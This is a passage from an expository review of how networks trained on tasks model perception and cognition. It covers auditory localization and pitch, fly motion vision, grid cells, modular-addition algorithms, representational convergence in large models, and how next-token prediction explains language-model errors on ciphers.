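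Francl and McDermott then repeated classic hearing experiments on ten trained networks, using clicks, tones and bursts of noise that the networks had not been trained on. Like people, the networks located low-pitched sounds mainly by the difference in arrival time between the ears, and high-pitched sounds mainly by the difference in loudness. When they filtered sounds as a different person's ears would, the networks could still tell left from right but could no longer judge the height of the source well. People have the same difficulty when experimenters put moulds in their ears. The networks also showed the precedence effect.

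Finally, Francl and McDermott trained new networks in three unnatural worlds and repeated all the experiments. In each case, the overall results were less like people's.

| Change to the training world | Where the networks differed most from people |
|---|---|
| No echoes | The precedence effect disappeared, and the networks used differences in arrival time abnormally |
| No background noise | The benefit of hearing a wider range of frequencies was abnormal |
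| Artificial sounds with a narrow range of frequencies | The effect of listening through another person's ears was abnormal |

Training a network in an echo-free world provides better evidence about the cause of the precedence effect than training it in a natural world. Suppose one theory attributes the effect to echoes and another to the structure of the ears. Both predict that a network with human ears, trained in a natural world, will show the effect, so finding it there favours neither. They make different predictions about a network with the same ears trained without echoes. The effect disappeared in that network, which counts against the theory that the structure of the ears is enough to produce it.

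The precedence effect remained largely unchanged in the other two worlds. This rules out the explanation that any unnatural training damages the networks' hearing in general, since the effect should then have disappeared in those worlds too.

These experiments show what the networks needed to acquire the effect, but people might have acquired it in another way. The many other similarities between the networks and people make this less likely but don't rule it out. The training also doesn't separate evolution from individual learning, so the results don't show whether a child who grew up without echoes would lack the effect. The simulated world was also simplified, in that neither the listener nor the sounds moved, and sounds were equally likely to come from every direction.

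*Task-optimized models of sensory uncertainty reproduce human confidence judgments* describes a later model that outputs a probability distribution over directions instead of a single answer. This brings the method closer to the ideal observer and lets researchers compare the network's uncertainty with people's confidence.

### Is pitch perception shaped by the ear or by the sounds?

Researchers can use the same approach to decide between environmental and anatomical explanations. Most sounds with a clear pitch, such as sung vowels, contain harmonics, which are whole-number multiples of a fundamental frequency. If the fundamental is 200 hertz (cycles per second), the harmonics are at 200, 400, 600 hertz and so on. People distinguish pitches precisely when low-numbered harmonics are present and poorly when only high-numbered ones are. The usual explanation is that the cochlea, the part of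 the inner ear that separates frequencies, can separate only the low-numbered harmonics.

In *Deep neural network models reveal interplay of peripheral coding and stimulus statistics* (2021), Saddler, Gonzalez and McDermott trained 400 networks with different architectures to identify the fundamental frequency of short clips of speech and music in background noise. Each network received its input from a detailed simulation of the auditory nerve. The ten best networks reproduced the main results of five classic experiments on people. In four of the five experiments, networks that performed better on the training task behaved more like people.

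To test the usual explanation, the researchers trained networks with cochlear filters twice as broad or twice as narrow as human ones. This made little difference, and performance still changed from good to poor at around the sixth harmonic.

Speech and music have most of their energy at low frequencies. When Saddler and colleagues instead trained networks on artificial tones with most of their energy at high frequencies, the networks distinguished pitches well when only high-numbered harmonics were present and poorly when only low-numbered ones were. Their results correlated with people's at −0.98. The simulated cochlea was the same as before, so the cochlea cannot be what prevents people from using high-numbered harmonics. The information is available, but people who hear natural sounds have little reason to learn to use it.

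Background noise also explains why people hear a pitch at the fundamental frequency even when that frequency is missing and only higher harmonics are present. Networks trained without noise were much worse at this. Without noise, the fundamental is always audible, so a network can rely on it. Noise sometimes hides the fundamental, which makes the higher harmonics useful.

The ear still matters, though. When Saddler and colleagues let networks learn their own filters from raw sound waves, the filters differed from those of the cochlea, and the networks matched human results less closely in two of the five experiments. They suggest that many hearing tasks shaped the cochlea, so training on pitch alone does not reproduce it.

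The timing of nerve signals matters too. Auditory nerve fibres tend to fire at a particular point in each cycle of a sound wave, probably up to at least 3,000 hertz in people. Scientists disagree about how much the brain uses this timing. Saddler and McDermott (*Models optimized for real-world tasks*, 2024) trained networks with simulated nerves that kept precise timing up to about 3,000, 1,000, 320 or 50 hertz.

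| Task | Effect of lowering the limit from 3,000 to 50 hertz | Limit above which networks did not become more like people |
|---|---|---|
| Locating sounds | Average error rose by 6.4 degrees | 1,000 hertz |
| Recognising voices | Accuracy fell by 10.5 percent | 320 hertz |
| Recognising words | Accuracy fell by 2.1 percent | 320 hertz |

It has long been unclear why people cannot detect differences in arrival time between the ears for pure tones above about 1,500 hertz, since the auditory nerve seems to carry the necessary timing. The 3,000-hertz networks could detect these differences, but they located natural sounds in noise no better than the 1,000-hertz networks did. This suggests that natural selection would have favoured the ability weakly, if at all.

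In the brain, signals from each ear lose some timing precision before they meet. When Saddler and McDermott made a similar change to the 3,000-hertz networks, the networks also lost the ability to use high-frequency differences but located natural sounds just as well. The researchers note that the timing limit of the human nerve might be lower than 3,000 hertz. Their explanation would still apply, because it concerns what precise timing is useful for.

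Even the 50-hertz networks showed the precedence effect, apparently because they had learned to use differences in loudness at the start of a sound. A network can therefore learn the effect without precise timing, but the networks Francl and McDermott trained without echoes did not show it.

### Wiring and task in the fly's visual system

In these studies of hearing, no unit in the network corresponds to a particular neuron. Researchers know the wiring of the fruit fly's visual system well enough to build a network in which each unit does. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) combined a wiring diagram with the task of detecting motion in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*. Physiologists have studied motion detection in flies for decades. Clark and Fitzgerald (2024) explain in *Optimization in Visual Motion Estimation* that visual neurons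 have to compute motion from how light changes over time at different points, because they cannot detect it directly.

Lappalainen and colleagues built and tested their model as follows:

1. They created 45,669 model neurons of 64 types, and connected two neurons only if the wiring diagram showed a connection.
2. They made the strength of each connection proportional to the number of synapses, the contact points between two neurons. Separate data on signalling molecules and receptors showed whether each connection excites or inhibits.
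3. This left 734 unknown numbers, such as how quickly each type of neuron responds. Without the wiring diagram there would have been more than a million.
4. They trained the unknown numbers so that a small additional network could work out the motion in videos from the model's activity. They used no recordings of neurons.
5. They repeated the training to get 50 models, and compared the ten that performed the task best with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

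Some visual neurons respond to increases in light and others to decreases. Physiologists had established which change 32 cell types respond to, and the median prediction of the ten models was correct for all of them. The models also correctly predicted that T4 cells respond to moving bright edges and T5 cells to moving dark edges. They correctly predicted that each of these cells responds most strongly to motion in a particular direction, while the cells that provide their input do not. The models made at least one mistake, predicting the wrong response to brief flashes for Tm4, a cell type that provides input to T5.

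To separate the contributions of wiring and task, Lappalainen and colleagues removed them one at a time. Models with the full wiring but random values for the unknown parameters still predicted which cells prefer light or dark. They predicted direction preferences poorly, so these depended on the task. Models trained on the task but given only which cell types connect predicted neural activity poorly in general. Tests of intermediate versions showed that predicting preferences for light or dark requires information about which connections excite and which inhibit. Predicting direction preferences also requires the number of synapses.

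The full wiring and the task together still left more than one solution. In the brain, one kind of T4 cell responds to upward motion. It did so in some of the 50 models, but in others it responded to downward motion, and in the rest it preferred no direction. The upward group had the lowest average error on the task, but the downward group's error was less than half a percent higher. The two groups also differed in whether two types of input cell preferred light or dark, so a recording from one cell type could correct the predictions for others.

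Wiring might constrain activity less in other circuits. The researchers trained artificial networks to classify handwritten digits, then tried to reconstruct their activity from the task and a list of which neurons connect. The typical correlation between real and reconstructed responses was 0.85 when 10 percent of the possible connections existed, but 0.38 when 80 percent did. Adding estimates of connection strength raised it above 0.9 in both cases. The success with the fly therefore probably depended partly on its sparse wiring and on the synapse counts.

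Some researchers start with the wiring, without assuming a task. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, analysed the connections of six other cell types in the fly's visual system and predicted that they help the fly see shapes. Lappalainen and colleagues instead assumed a function and used it to work out what individual cells do. Given the fly's wiring, their model explains why T4 cells prefer a direction of motion, but it does not explain why the fly has that wiring.

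### What does a good prediction score show?

Researchers usually compare networks with visual cortex by measuring how well a weighted sum of a network's units predicts neural responses, much as Yamins and colleagues did. A network can score well because it shares some information with a brain area, even if the two have different functions. For example, any network whose units respond differently to faces and chairs will predict some of the activity of a neuron that responds to faces.

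*Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (2025) shows how little one can learn from such a score. Researchers compared object-recognition networks with three pathways in the visual system. The ventral pathway, which includes IT cortex, supports recognition, while scientists usually associate the dorsal pathway with location and action. Yet the standard score was higher for the dorsal pathway (0.232) than for the ventral one (0.180), so someone relying on it might conclude that the dorsal pathway recognises objects. An untrained network scored about half as high for each pathway.

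A stricter measure, which limits how freely researchers can recombine the networks' units, gave 0.187 for the ventral pathway but only 0.058 for the dorsal one, close to the result for an untrained network. This supports the original claim that recognition is specially linked to the ventral pathway, but the standard score could not have established it.

A network can also learn distinctions that its task does not reward. *Deep neural network model of sound localization replicates “what” and “where” representations* trained a network only to locate sounds, but one of the network's middle layers still separated the six types of sound in the training set. Someone who found the same pattern in a brain area might wrongly conclude that the area's function is to identify sounds.

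*Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) proposes a more demanding comparison. If a network layer is a good model of V4, it should resemble every other visual area about as much as V4 in another individual's brain does. This test revealed shortcomings in current models that a single score for each area can hide.

### Do better networks still make better models of the brain?

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) argue in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that improvements in artificial vision no longer automatically benefit neuroscience, although the early results suggested they would. They examined Brain-Score, a public ranking of how well networks match the brains and behaviour of primates. Scores for IT cortex rose with accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, until networks reached about 70 percent accuracy. At that point the best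 networks explained about half of the variance in neural responses, and more accurate networks have explained less.

Linsley and colleagues found a similar reversal when they compared hundreds of networks with a different set of IT recordings. Of these networks, 111 recognised objects as accurately as people. EVA-02, a 2023 network that was more accurate than people, predicted IT responses no better than a 2019 network.

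Some researchers think the newest networks recognise objects differently from primates. In an online game, people marked the parts of photographs they considered important for recognising an object. The researchers compared these marks with the pixels that most affected each network's decision. Agreement increased with the networks' accuracy up to a point and then fell sharply, as networks began to use backgrounds, textures and even watermarks.

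One reply is that the training is at fault, not the use of networks as models. When Linsley and colleagues trained networks to rely on the parts of images that people had marked, the networks predicted IT responses better. But this training used human judgements, so it cannot explain why people rely on those parts. To explain that, they propose training networks on data closer to what animals experience.

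The experiments on hearing support this proposal, since networks trained in unnatural worlds were less like people. Labelled photographs from the internet are also unlike what a monkey naturally sees. But if researchers can blame the training data for every mismatch between a network and a brain, they have the same freedom as a theorist who chooses a prior to fit the behaviour. They need to say in advance which change to the data should make a network more like a brain, and then test whether it does.

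More recent evidence suggests that scores level off instead of falling. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, compared more than 600 networks with eight sets of recordings from people and monkeys. They described how the score *S* depends on the amount of training data, the size of the network or the computation used in training, *X*, with the formula

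*S* = *E* − *A*(*X* + 10<sup>*λ*</sup>)<sup>−*α*</sup>,

where *E* is the highest score the curve approaches, and *A*, *α* and *λ* are constants fitted to the results. If *α* were 0.5, for example, then for large *X* a network would need four times as much data to halve its distance from *E*. Scores rose and then levelled off for all eight sets of recordings. More training data helped more than larger networks did.

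This does not directly contradict Linsley and colleagues. With positive *A* and *α*, the formula can describe a curve that levels off but not one that turns down. Gokce and colleagues also plotted scores against the resources used in training, not accuracy. However, they tested the formula on networks they had not used to fit it, including some very large ones, and these followed the predicted curves. Both groups agree that further scaling of current methods is unlikely to produce much better models of visual cortex.

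Training on more sounds may still improve network models of hearing. Alavilli and McDermott (2026), in *From sound to source*, found that networks trained on larger sets of sounds matched both human behaviour and brain responses more closely.

Gokce and colleagues also found ways to raise the scores in vision, but these help less to explain why the brain works as it does. Further training on neural recordings usually helped, and the improvement often carried over to other sets of recordings, but a network trained this way resembles the brain partly because it was trained on brain data. Using more recordings to fit the weighted sums had the largest effect, although it left the networks unchanged.

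Their results also show that high scores are weak evidence about architecture. After a little training, a network modelled on the visual system scored much better than vision transformers, which engineers developed without reference to the brain. With enough data, the transformers caught up and could overtake it.

Experiments that alter the environment depend less on these scores. They test whether a behaviour appears or disappears when one feature of the training environment changes, so a network can provide useful evidence even if it predicts neural activity imperfectly. Rideaux and Welchman did this for motion by reversing the relation between contrast and speed in their training images. For object recognition, researchers could remove watermarks or informative backgrounds from the training photographs, keep everything else the same, and test whether networks begin to rely on the same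 parts of an object as people do.

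## Does the same task force the same mechanism?

The fly models of Lappalainen and colleagues shared one task and one wiring diagram but had different preferred directions of motion. In *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021), the philosopher Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins, the neuroscientist whose networks predicted responses in IT cortex, argue that such differences should shrink as tasks get harder.

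### Why harder tasks should have fewer solutions

Cao and Yamins picture a landscape in which each point is one setting of all the adjustable numbers in a network, and the point's height is how well the network performs the task with that setting. Training moves a network uphill, and natural selection moves a species uphill in the same way. If there is only one peak, or all the peaks are close together, then any two systems that perform well must be alike, and they have their features because the task requires them. If the peaks are far apart, a system's features depend largely on where it started.

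Cao and Yamins call one task harder than another if everything that can do the harder task can also do the easier one. For example, far fewer networks can sort photographs into a thousand categories than can tell two simple shapes apart on a plain grey background. Harder tasks have smaller sets of solutions, which Cao and Yamins call the contravariance principle. They conclude that researchers should train networks on realistic tasks rather than simplified ones, because a simplified task has many solutions that no brain uses. They also recommend using networks only just large enough for the task.

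As they acknowledge, the principle is a tautology. It guarantees that harder tasks have fewer solutions, but not that those solutions are alike. Suppose a hundred possible networks can do the easy task and only two of them can do the hard one. Those two could be the least similar pair in the hundred. The definition also doesn't rank most pairs of tasks. One system might recognise objects but be unable to find its way home, while another might do the reverse, so neither task counts as harder.

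Cao and Yamins therefore treat the principle as a rule of thumb that applies only when the brain and the network face similar tasks with similar resources. Even then, we should expect them to be similar only in ways that matter for the task, just as the fins of unrelated animals are similar in ways that matter for swimming. Finding only one solution in nature also doesn't prove that the task required it, since others may have been possible but never evolved.

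Cao and Yamins's other argument adapts one made by some philosophers of science, that it would be a miracle if false theories kept making accurate predictions. Networks trained only on labelled photographs predict the activity of neurons in monkeys. Cao and Yamins argue that this would be an extraordinary coincidence if the networks and the monkeys' brains had nothing important in common.

The philosopher Colin Howson objected that the original argument works only if a false theory would rarely succeed. If a network has a 90 percent chance of a good score when it shares the brain's mechanism and a 1 percent chance when it does not, a good score multiplies the odds of a shared mechanism by 90. If networks with a different mechanism instead reach that score 45 percent of the time, the odds only double. Cao and Yamins accept this condition and argue that vision meets it, because untrained networks,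 older models and layers matched to the wrong brain area all predicted neurons less well. Those comparisons show that training on the task matters, but not how often a network with a different mechanism would do just as well.

### Grid cells as a test case

Grid cells are a good test of these arguments because researchers know a lot about both the task and the brain's solution. These neurons are in the medial entorhinal cortex of mammals. Each one fires whenever the animal reaches a corner of an imaginary lattice of equilateral triangles covering the floor. Grid cells form groups called modules, and the lattices of cells in the same module are shifted copies of one another. A rodent has a handful of modules with different spacings.

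*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) reviews theories of grid cells and describes strong evidence that they help with path integration, or tracking one's position from one's own speed and direction. For example, when experimenters removed a type of receptor from the part of the mouse brain that contains grid cells, this disrupted the grid cells but not other spatial cells, and the mice became worse at path integration.

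Several groups reported that artificial networks trained on path integration develop units similar to grid cells. *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks* (Cueva and Wei, 2018) was an early report. In a recurrent network, the units' activity at one moment feeds back into the network at the next, so the network can keep a running estimate of position. If path integration alone reliably produced grid cells, it would be a striking example of a task that determines its solution.

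In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) trained more than 11,000 networks to track their position in a simulated square room 2.2 metres wide. Each network received its starting position and then its velocity as it moved. They counted a network as successful if its average error was below 10 centimetres, and as possibly having grid cells if at least one unit scored high enough for grid-like activity. Most networks learned to track their position, but few developed grid-like activity.

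Whether grids appeared depended mainly on how the network had to report its position. Networks that reported coordinates did not develop grids. Other networks had to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells, neurons that fire at one or a few locations. When each place cell's activity was a simple bump, highest at one location and falling off around it, these networks did not develop grids either. Grids appeared when the researchers subtracted a broader bump from the original one, but almost never unless the two bumps had about the same total.

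The reason is that any spatial pattern is a sum of waves of different lengths. In a simple bump, the longest waves are the strongest. Subtracting a broader bump with the same total cancels them, which leaves waves of intermediate length as the strongest. If the narrow bump has width *σ* and the broad one 2*σ*, the power at spatial frequency *k* is proportional to

(e<sup>−*σ*²*k*²/2</sup> − e<sup>−2*σ*²*k*²</sup>)<sup>2</sup>.

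This is zero at *k* = 0 and greatest at about *k* = 0.96/*σ*, a wavelength of about 6.5*σ*. For a bump with *σ* = 12 centimetres, that wavelength is about 78 centimetres. Training a network to reproduce such targets pushes it towards that wavelength, whether or not it tracks its position.

The results fit this explanation. Grid spacing increased with the bump width that the researchers chose, and almost every network had only one spacing, whereas animals have several. The effect was also fragile. In 1,086 runs, Schaeffer and colleagues varied the relative heights of the two bumps within the range where theory allows grids. Only one run did as well as the equal-total version, and two repeats of that run with different random starting values did not. When the researchers made the simulated place cells more realistic, with several fields of different sizes, the networks still tracked position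 well but had no grid cells.

### Where the grid cell dispute stands

The critics had used a theory from *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2019) to explain some of these results. The theory's proponents, now including Yamins, replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2022) that the failures confirm the theory, because grid cells appear reliably when it predicts them and don't appear when it doesn't.

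In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) answered that the theory concerns the targets and not path integration. They pointed out that networks with no velocity input can develop grids from the same targets. Yet in the first highlight of *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) attributed grids to training on path integration with nonnegative firing. The two sides also disagree about how much the bump's width affects the result. In their reply, the theory's proponents tested widths from 11 to 13 centimetres, while Schaeffer and colleagues tested 8 to 20 and found that grids often disappeared. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* that grid cells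 in animals probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

Critics of the original claim are right that path integration alone does not produce grid patterns, since thousands of networks track position without them. But path integration may still be one of several factors that together produce them.

Dorrell and Whittington conclude that path integration is needed to produce the aligned lattices of a real module. Without it, the subtracted bumps produce lattices in two orientations 30 degrees apart. Training the network to track its position as well makes them line up. Alignment helps with path integration because, in a module of shifted copies of one lattice, the currently active cell and the animal's movement determine which cell should fire next, anywhere in the room. A code that only had to specify positions would not use this arrangement, because all the cells' firing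 patterns repeat over the same distances and directions, so places one repeat apart produce the same activity across the whole module.

Dorrell and Whittington also calculated the best code for a small number of neurons under different requirements. Unlike a "nonlinear" objective, a "linear" one keeps rewarding greater separation between positions that are already easy to tell apart.

| Objective | Without path integration | With path integration |
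|---|---|---|
| Linear | Place cells with one field each | One grid module |
| Nonlinear | Place cells with several fields | Several grid modules |

When there are more neurons than positions to distinguish, ordinary place cells are best in all four cases. So the brain's solution depends on the task, how the brain uses the code and how many neurons are available. The nonlinear objective comes from Dorrell's own earlier work, but Schaeffer and colleagues have since used it, along with other objectives, to train networks that develop several aligned modules. The explanation does not yet extend to three dimensions, where grid cells seem to have irregularly scattered fields.

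Even when networks develop grid cells, they may not use them as animals do. In the leading model of the brain, some cells respond to both a lattice of locations and a direction of movement, and they pass activity to grid cells whose lattices are shifted in that direction. Measured connections between the cells fit this model. Standard recurrent networks instead split path integration into two one-dimensional problems. They track position with units that respond in parallel stripes, and they build grid cells from these units. Such networks can path-integrate without their grid cells. Researchers use the term "solution degeneracy" for cases where different internal mechanisms perform one task equally well.

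Grid cells are also a problem for the no-miracles argument. An earlier study had found that networks trained on path integration predict activity in a mouse's entorhinal cortex almost as well as other mice do. Schaeffer and colleagues were puzzled that such networks had few grid cells and only one module. They suggested that networks with more varied activity give researchers more patterns to combine when fitting the recordings. In the networks they examined, scores rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of dimensions the activity effectively used. Other groups found the same relation in monkey vision and human hearing. This makes high scores less surprising even if the networks and the brain use different mechanisms, though the correlation doesn't prove that dimensionality causes them.

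### Adding numbers on a clock face

Researchers can analyse networks more completely when the task is very simple. One such task is modular addition, which is addition on a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to add this way with 59 numbers instead of 12. They described two algorithms in networks that made no mistakes.

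Both algorithms place the numbers evenly around a circle. On an ordinary clock, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90.

- The *clock* algorithm adds the angles. The sum is 390 degrees, which is the same as 30, the position of 1.
- The *pizza* algorithm averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle at 15 degrees. Doubling that angle also gives 30.

A network gives every possible answer *c* a score and picks the highest. If *w* is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the scores for the inputs *a* and *b* are

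clock: cos[*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)]

pizza: |cos[*w*(*a* − *b*)/2]| × cos[*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)].

The extra factor in the pizza formula, the distance of the average from the centre, makes the algorithm unreliable for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On an ordinary clock, 1 and 7 average to the exact centre, and so do 2 and 8, although the two pairs have different sums. The networks compensated by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. A pizza network was right 32.8 percent of the time with only one circle left intact, and 91.4 percent with three.

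The networks' design influenced which algorithm they learned. The clock algorithm requires multiplication, which a transformer can do with attention, a mechanism that weights inputs by their content. The pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which the other layers compute easily. When Zhong and colleagues gradually reduced the role of attention, the networks switched from the clock algorithm to the pizza algorithm, although the task and the training data stayed the same.

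Most of the networks may have used neither algorithm. Only 34 percent of one-layer networks and 6 to 12 percent of deeper ones met Zhong and colleagues' strict criterion for a circular arrangement. Some networks arranged the numbers along a line or a complicated curve, and the researchers left those for later study. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless describes circles as a robust regularity and cites seven studies, including the one by Zhong and colleagues.

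Other researchers doubt that the clock and the pizza are different. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded one trained network of each kind from the original study. They examined units in groups that shared a frequency, rather than one by one. Each frequency corresponds to one ordering of the numbers around the circle. The inputs to each group formed the same flat disc in both networks. The researchers conclude that the clock algorithm could exist but does not arise naturally. The network's design still affected the geometry somewhat. A simpler network that received the two numbers side by side, without adding their representations first, formed the surface of a doughnut in four dimensions.

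McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that all these networks carry out one abstract algorithm. It resembles an old method for identifying a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder leaves several candidates, and only one number is on both lists. In the networks, each frequency *f* narrows down the answer in a similar but approximate way. With *n* numbers, the total score for an answer is roughly

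Σ<sub>*f*</sub> cos[2π*f*(*c* − *a* − *b*)/*n*].

With 59 numbers and a single frequency, the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.994, so a little noise could reverse their order. One of Zhong and colleagues' networks used the frequencies 3, 17 and 44, which give the right answer a score of 3 and the best wrong answer about 1.94.

Any two procedures look alike if they are described vaguely enough, so a common algorithm is interesting only if it leads to predictions. McCracken and colleagues proved that, for this algorithm, the number of frequencies needed for a clear margin grows only with the logarithm of *n*, and the networks they trained matched this prediction. But networks with one hidden layer and no learned arrangement of the numbers use every available frequency (29 for 59 numbers), so the shared algorithm does not determine how many frequencies a network uses.

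By Cao and Yamins's reasoning, a task this simple should have many solutions, so finding several doesn't refute their argument. Schaeffer and colleagues likewise conclude that path integration does not constrain networks enough to produce grid cells. But if researchers call a task too easy only after networks have solved it in different ways, no result could count against the principle. Testing it requires a measure of difficulty that researchers can apply beforehand.

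### Equal functions, different representations

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) mathematically analysed two-layer linear networks, which multiply the input by one set of weights and then by another. They found that two such networks can compute the same function with different representations, or different functions with similar representations.

Networks can do the same task with different weights. For example, a network with one hidden unit that has to multiply its input by 6 can use the weights 1 and 6, 2 and 3, or any other pair whose product is 6. With several hidden units, the first layer can also exaggerate some differences between inputs and shrink others, as long as the second layer reverses the change. Two networks can therefore give identical outputs even if inputs that produce similar hidden activity in one produce very different activity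 in the other. Conversely, two networks with the same first layer have identical hidden activity, but can give different outputs if their second layers differ.

Noise removes much of this freedom. If small random errors of equal size affect both weights *u* and *v*, the variance of the output for a given input is approximately proportional to *u*<sup>2</sup> + *v*<sup>2</sup>. This sum is 37 for the weights 1 and 6, 13 for 2 and 3, and 12, the minimum, when both weights are √6. Braun and colleagues found that networks robust to noise in their weights are limited to a much narrower range of representations, which must be specific to the task. So two systems may have similar representations because both had to cope with noise, not just because they compute the same function.

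### Do large models converge?

Large models might be the best case for the contravariance principle, because predicting text or images about almost anything is hard. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that models trained on very different data converge towards a shared representation of reality. They argued that general tasks, large capacity and a preference for simple solutions all drive this convergence. One piece of evidence is that when a vision model represents two pictures similarly, a language model tends to represent their captions similarly.

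A common way to measure how similarly a vision model and a language model represent the same things is to find the ten nearest neighbours of each picture in one model and of its caption in the other, and count how many match. The result depends on the number of pictures tested, because unrelated models would share about 1 percent of neighbours by chance with a thousand pictures and about 10 percent with a hundred.

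Other measures compare the overall arrangement of all the items. According to Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) showed that much of the apparent agreement between whole arrangements is an artefact of scale, while the agreement about near neighbours was more robust. Two maps can likewise agree about which villages are next to each other but place distant cities quite differently.

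Doshi, Zhou and colleagues proposed an explanation for this local similarity in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models* (October 2026). They invented pairs of languages whose sentences have a hidden tree structure. The two languages share the rules for the upper levels of the tree, which stand for meaning, but have different rules for the lower levels, which stand for vocabulary and local grammar. The best way to predict the next word is to infer the hidden levels from the words so far, then work back down the tree. A network that does this one step at a time should represent translations most similarly in its middle layers.

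Transformers trained on these languages did so, even when the researchers trained a separate network on each language. The similarity was greater when the languages shared more levels. The theory also predicted that translations would look more alike after subtracting the part of each layer that can be linearly predicted from the previous layer, because what remains is newly computed. Doshi and colleagues confirmed this in existing language models, which is better evidence than the match on invented languages.

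Two languages can have similar neighbourhoods in a network without sharing a common code. Doshi and colleagues call languages "aligned" only when the information they share lies along the same directions in the network, so that a classifier trained on one language also works on the other. In their experiments, alignment required enough sentences that mixed the two languages.

It doesn't imply a common algorithm either. For trees with four levels, the full procedure takes seven steps, but a five-step shortcut that does the downward part all at once predicts equally well. Trained networks resembled one or the other depending on how much data they had and how often the data mixed the languages. The theory also assumes that the data share an abstract structure. It explains how models could inherit similarities from such data, but not whether that structure belongs to reality or only to the way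 people describe it.

### What a task requires a system to represent

Dalla Riva's theorem gives a more exact account of what success at prediction requires. It considers a model that sorts possible states of the world into groups and predicts the next word from the context and the group. The lowest average loss such a model can reach is

(uncertainty that remains even if the state is known) + (cost of merging states).

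The cost is zero only if the model merges no states that lead to different predictions in the training contexts.

Suppose rain and sun are equally likely. In half of the contexts, the next word is either "umbrella" or "hat", and the probability of "umbrella" is 90 percent in rain and 10 percent in sun. In the other contexts, the weather makes no difference. A model that treats rain and sun as the same has to give "umbrella" a probability of 50 percent in the contexts where weather matters. This raises the prediction loss there from 0.47 bits to 1 bit per word, an increase of 0.53 bits, or about 0.27 bits averaged over all contexts. A model that predicts as well as possible must therefore distinguish rain from sun. If the training text never contained the contexts where weather matters, treating rain and sun as the same would not increase the loss, and the model could fail when those contexts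 appeared later.

The theorem describes the best possible predictor, which real training may not produce. When there is also pressure for simplicity, a network is most likely to lose the distinctions that improve its predictions only slightly. The theorem's requirement is also only a minimum, so a network can keep distinctions that its task does not need, as the sound-localisation network did when it separated types of sound.

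The calculation does not determine how a model should represent the weather. The model could use one unit or a thousand, and arrange the states on a line or a circle. Similarly, a network that tracks its position has to distinguish places but does not need a lattice, and one that adds on a clock face has to distinguish the 59 possible sums but does not need a disc. To predict those details, researchers also need to know constraints such as noise, energy and the number of neurons.

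Schaeffer and colleagues make a similar distinction. They expect any brain or artificial network that finds ripe apples in colour photographs to represent round red objects in some form. But there are many ways to spread that information over a large number of neurons, so they would expect individual neurons and artificial units to match only if the demands of the task outweighed every other difference between the two systems.

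## What does the training task predict about how a language model behaves?

Dalla Riva's theorem describes a perfect predictor, but real language models make mistakes. In *Embers of Autoregression*, which applied Anderson's three factors to machine learning, McCoy and colleagues used the models' training task to predict where the models would make mistakes. They call this the teleological approach, from *telos*, Greek for "goal".

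Language models learn mainly by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The network reads the beginning of a passage and gives each possible next token a probability. Training then adjusts the network to give the token that came next a higher probability. The network writes by choosing a token from its predictions, adding it to the text and repeating. Internet text contains sums, translations and summaries, so learning to predict it can teach a network many tasks that don't look like prediction.

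McCoy and colleagues expected a language model to be more accurate when the task is common in its training text, when the correct answer is probable text and, to a lesser degree, when the input is probable text. They expected this even for tasks where probability should make no difference, such as decoding a shift cipher. A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of one turns "How" into "Ipx". Moving each letter back decodes any message, however strange. A shift of 13, known as rot-13, is common online because people use it to hide puzzle hints.

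### Why probable answers should be easier

The network has to find the most probable output for a given input. By Bayes' rule,

*P*(output|input) ∝ *P*(input|output) × *P*(output).

For a cipher, *P*(input|output) measures how well a proposed answer fits the coded message, and *P*(output) is how probable that answer is as text. Only one answer fits, so *P*(input|output) should be zero for all the others, and *P*(output) should not matter. But a network's estimates are rarely perfect, so it usually gives wrong answers some probability, and gives more to those that are more probable as text.

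In one test, a rot-13 message said that people's names "were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 decoded "chanted" as "changed". If "changed" is 50 times as probable as "chanted" in that sentence, its answer depends on how strongly its reading of the code favours "chanted".

| Evidence for the correct word from the code | Probability of the correct word if it is "chanted" | Probability of the correct word if it is "changed" |
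|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 1 | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 10 to 1 | 17% | 99.8% |
| 1 to 1 | 2% | 98% |

A network that has often seen this cipher should be near the top row, and one that has hardly seen it should be near the bottom. The formula also explains why common tasks should be easier. In the bottom row, the code has no influence on the output, and the network produces whatever is most common. When GPT-4 was asked to decode a message with a shift of ten, it once answered with the beginning of "To be or not to be".

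The probability of the input should matter less often, when a network needs to have learned something about that particular input, such as a person's date of birth, which nobody can work out from a name. The formula describes the problem, at what Marr called the computational level. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that a network calculates the formula's two parts separately.

### The tests of 2023

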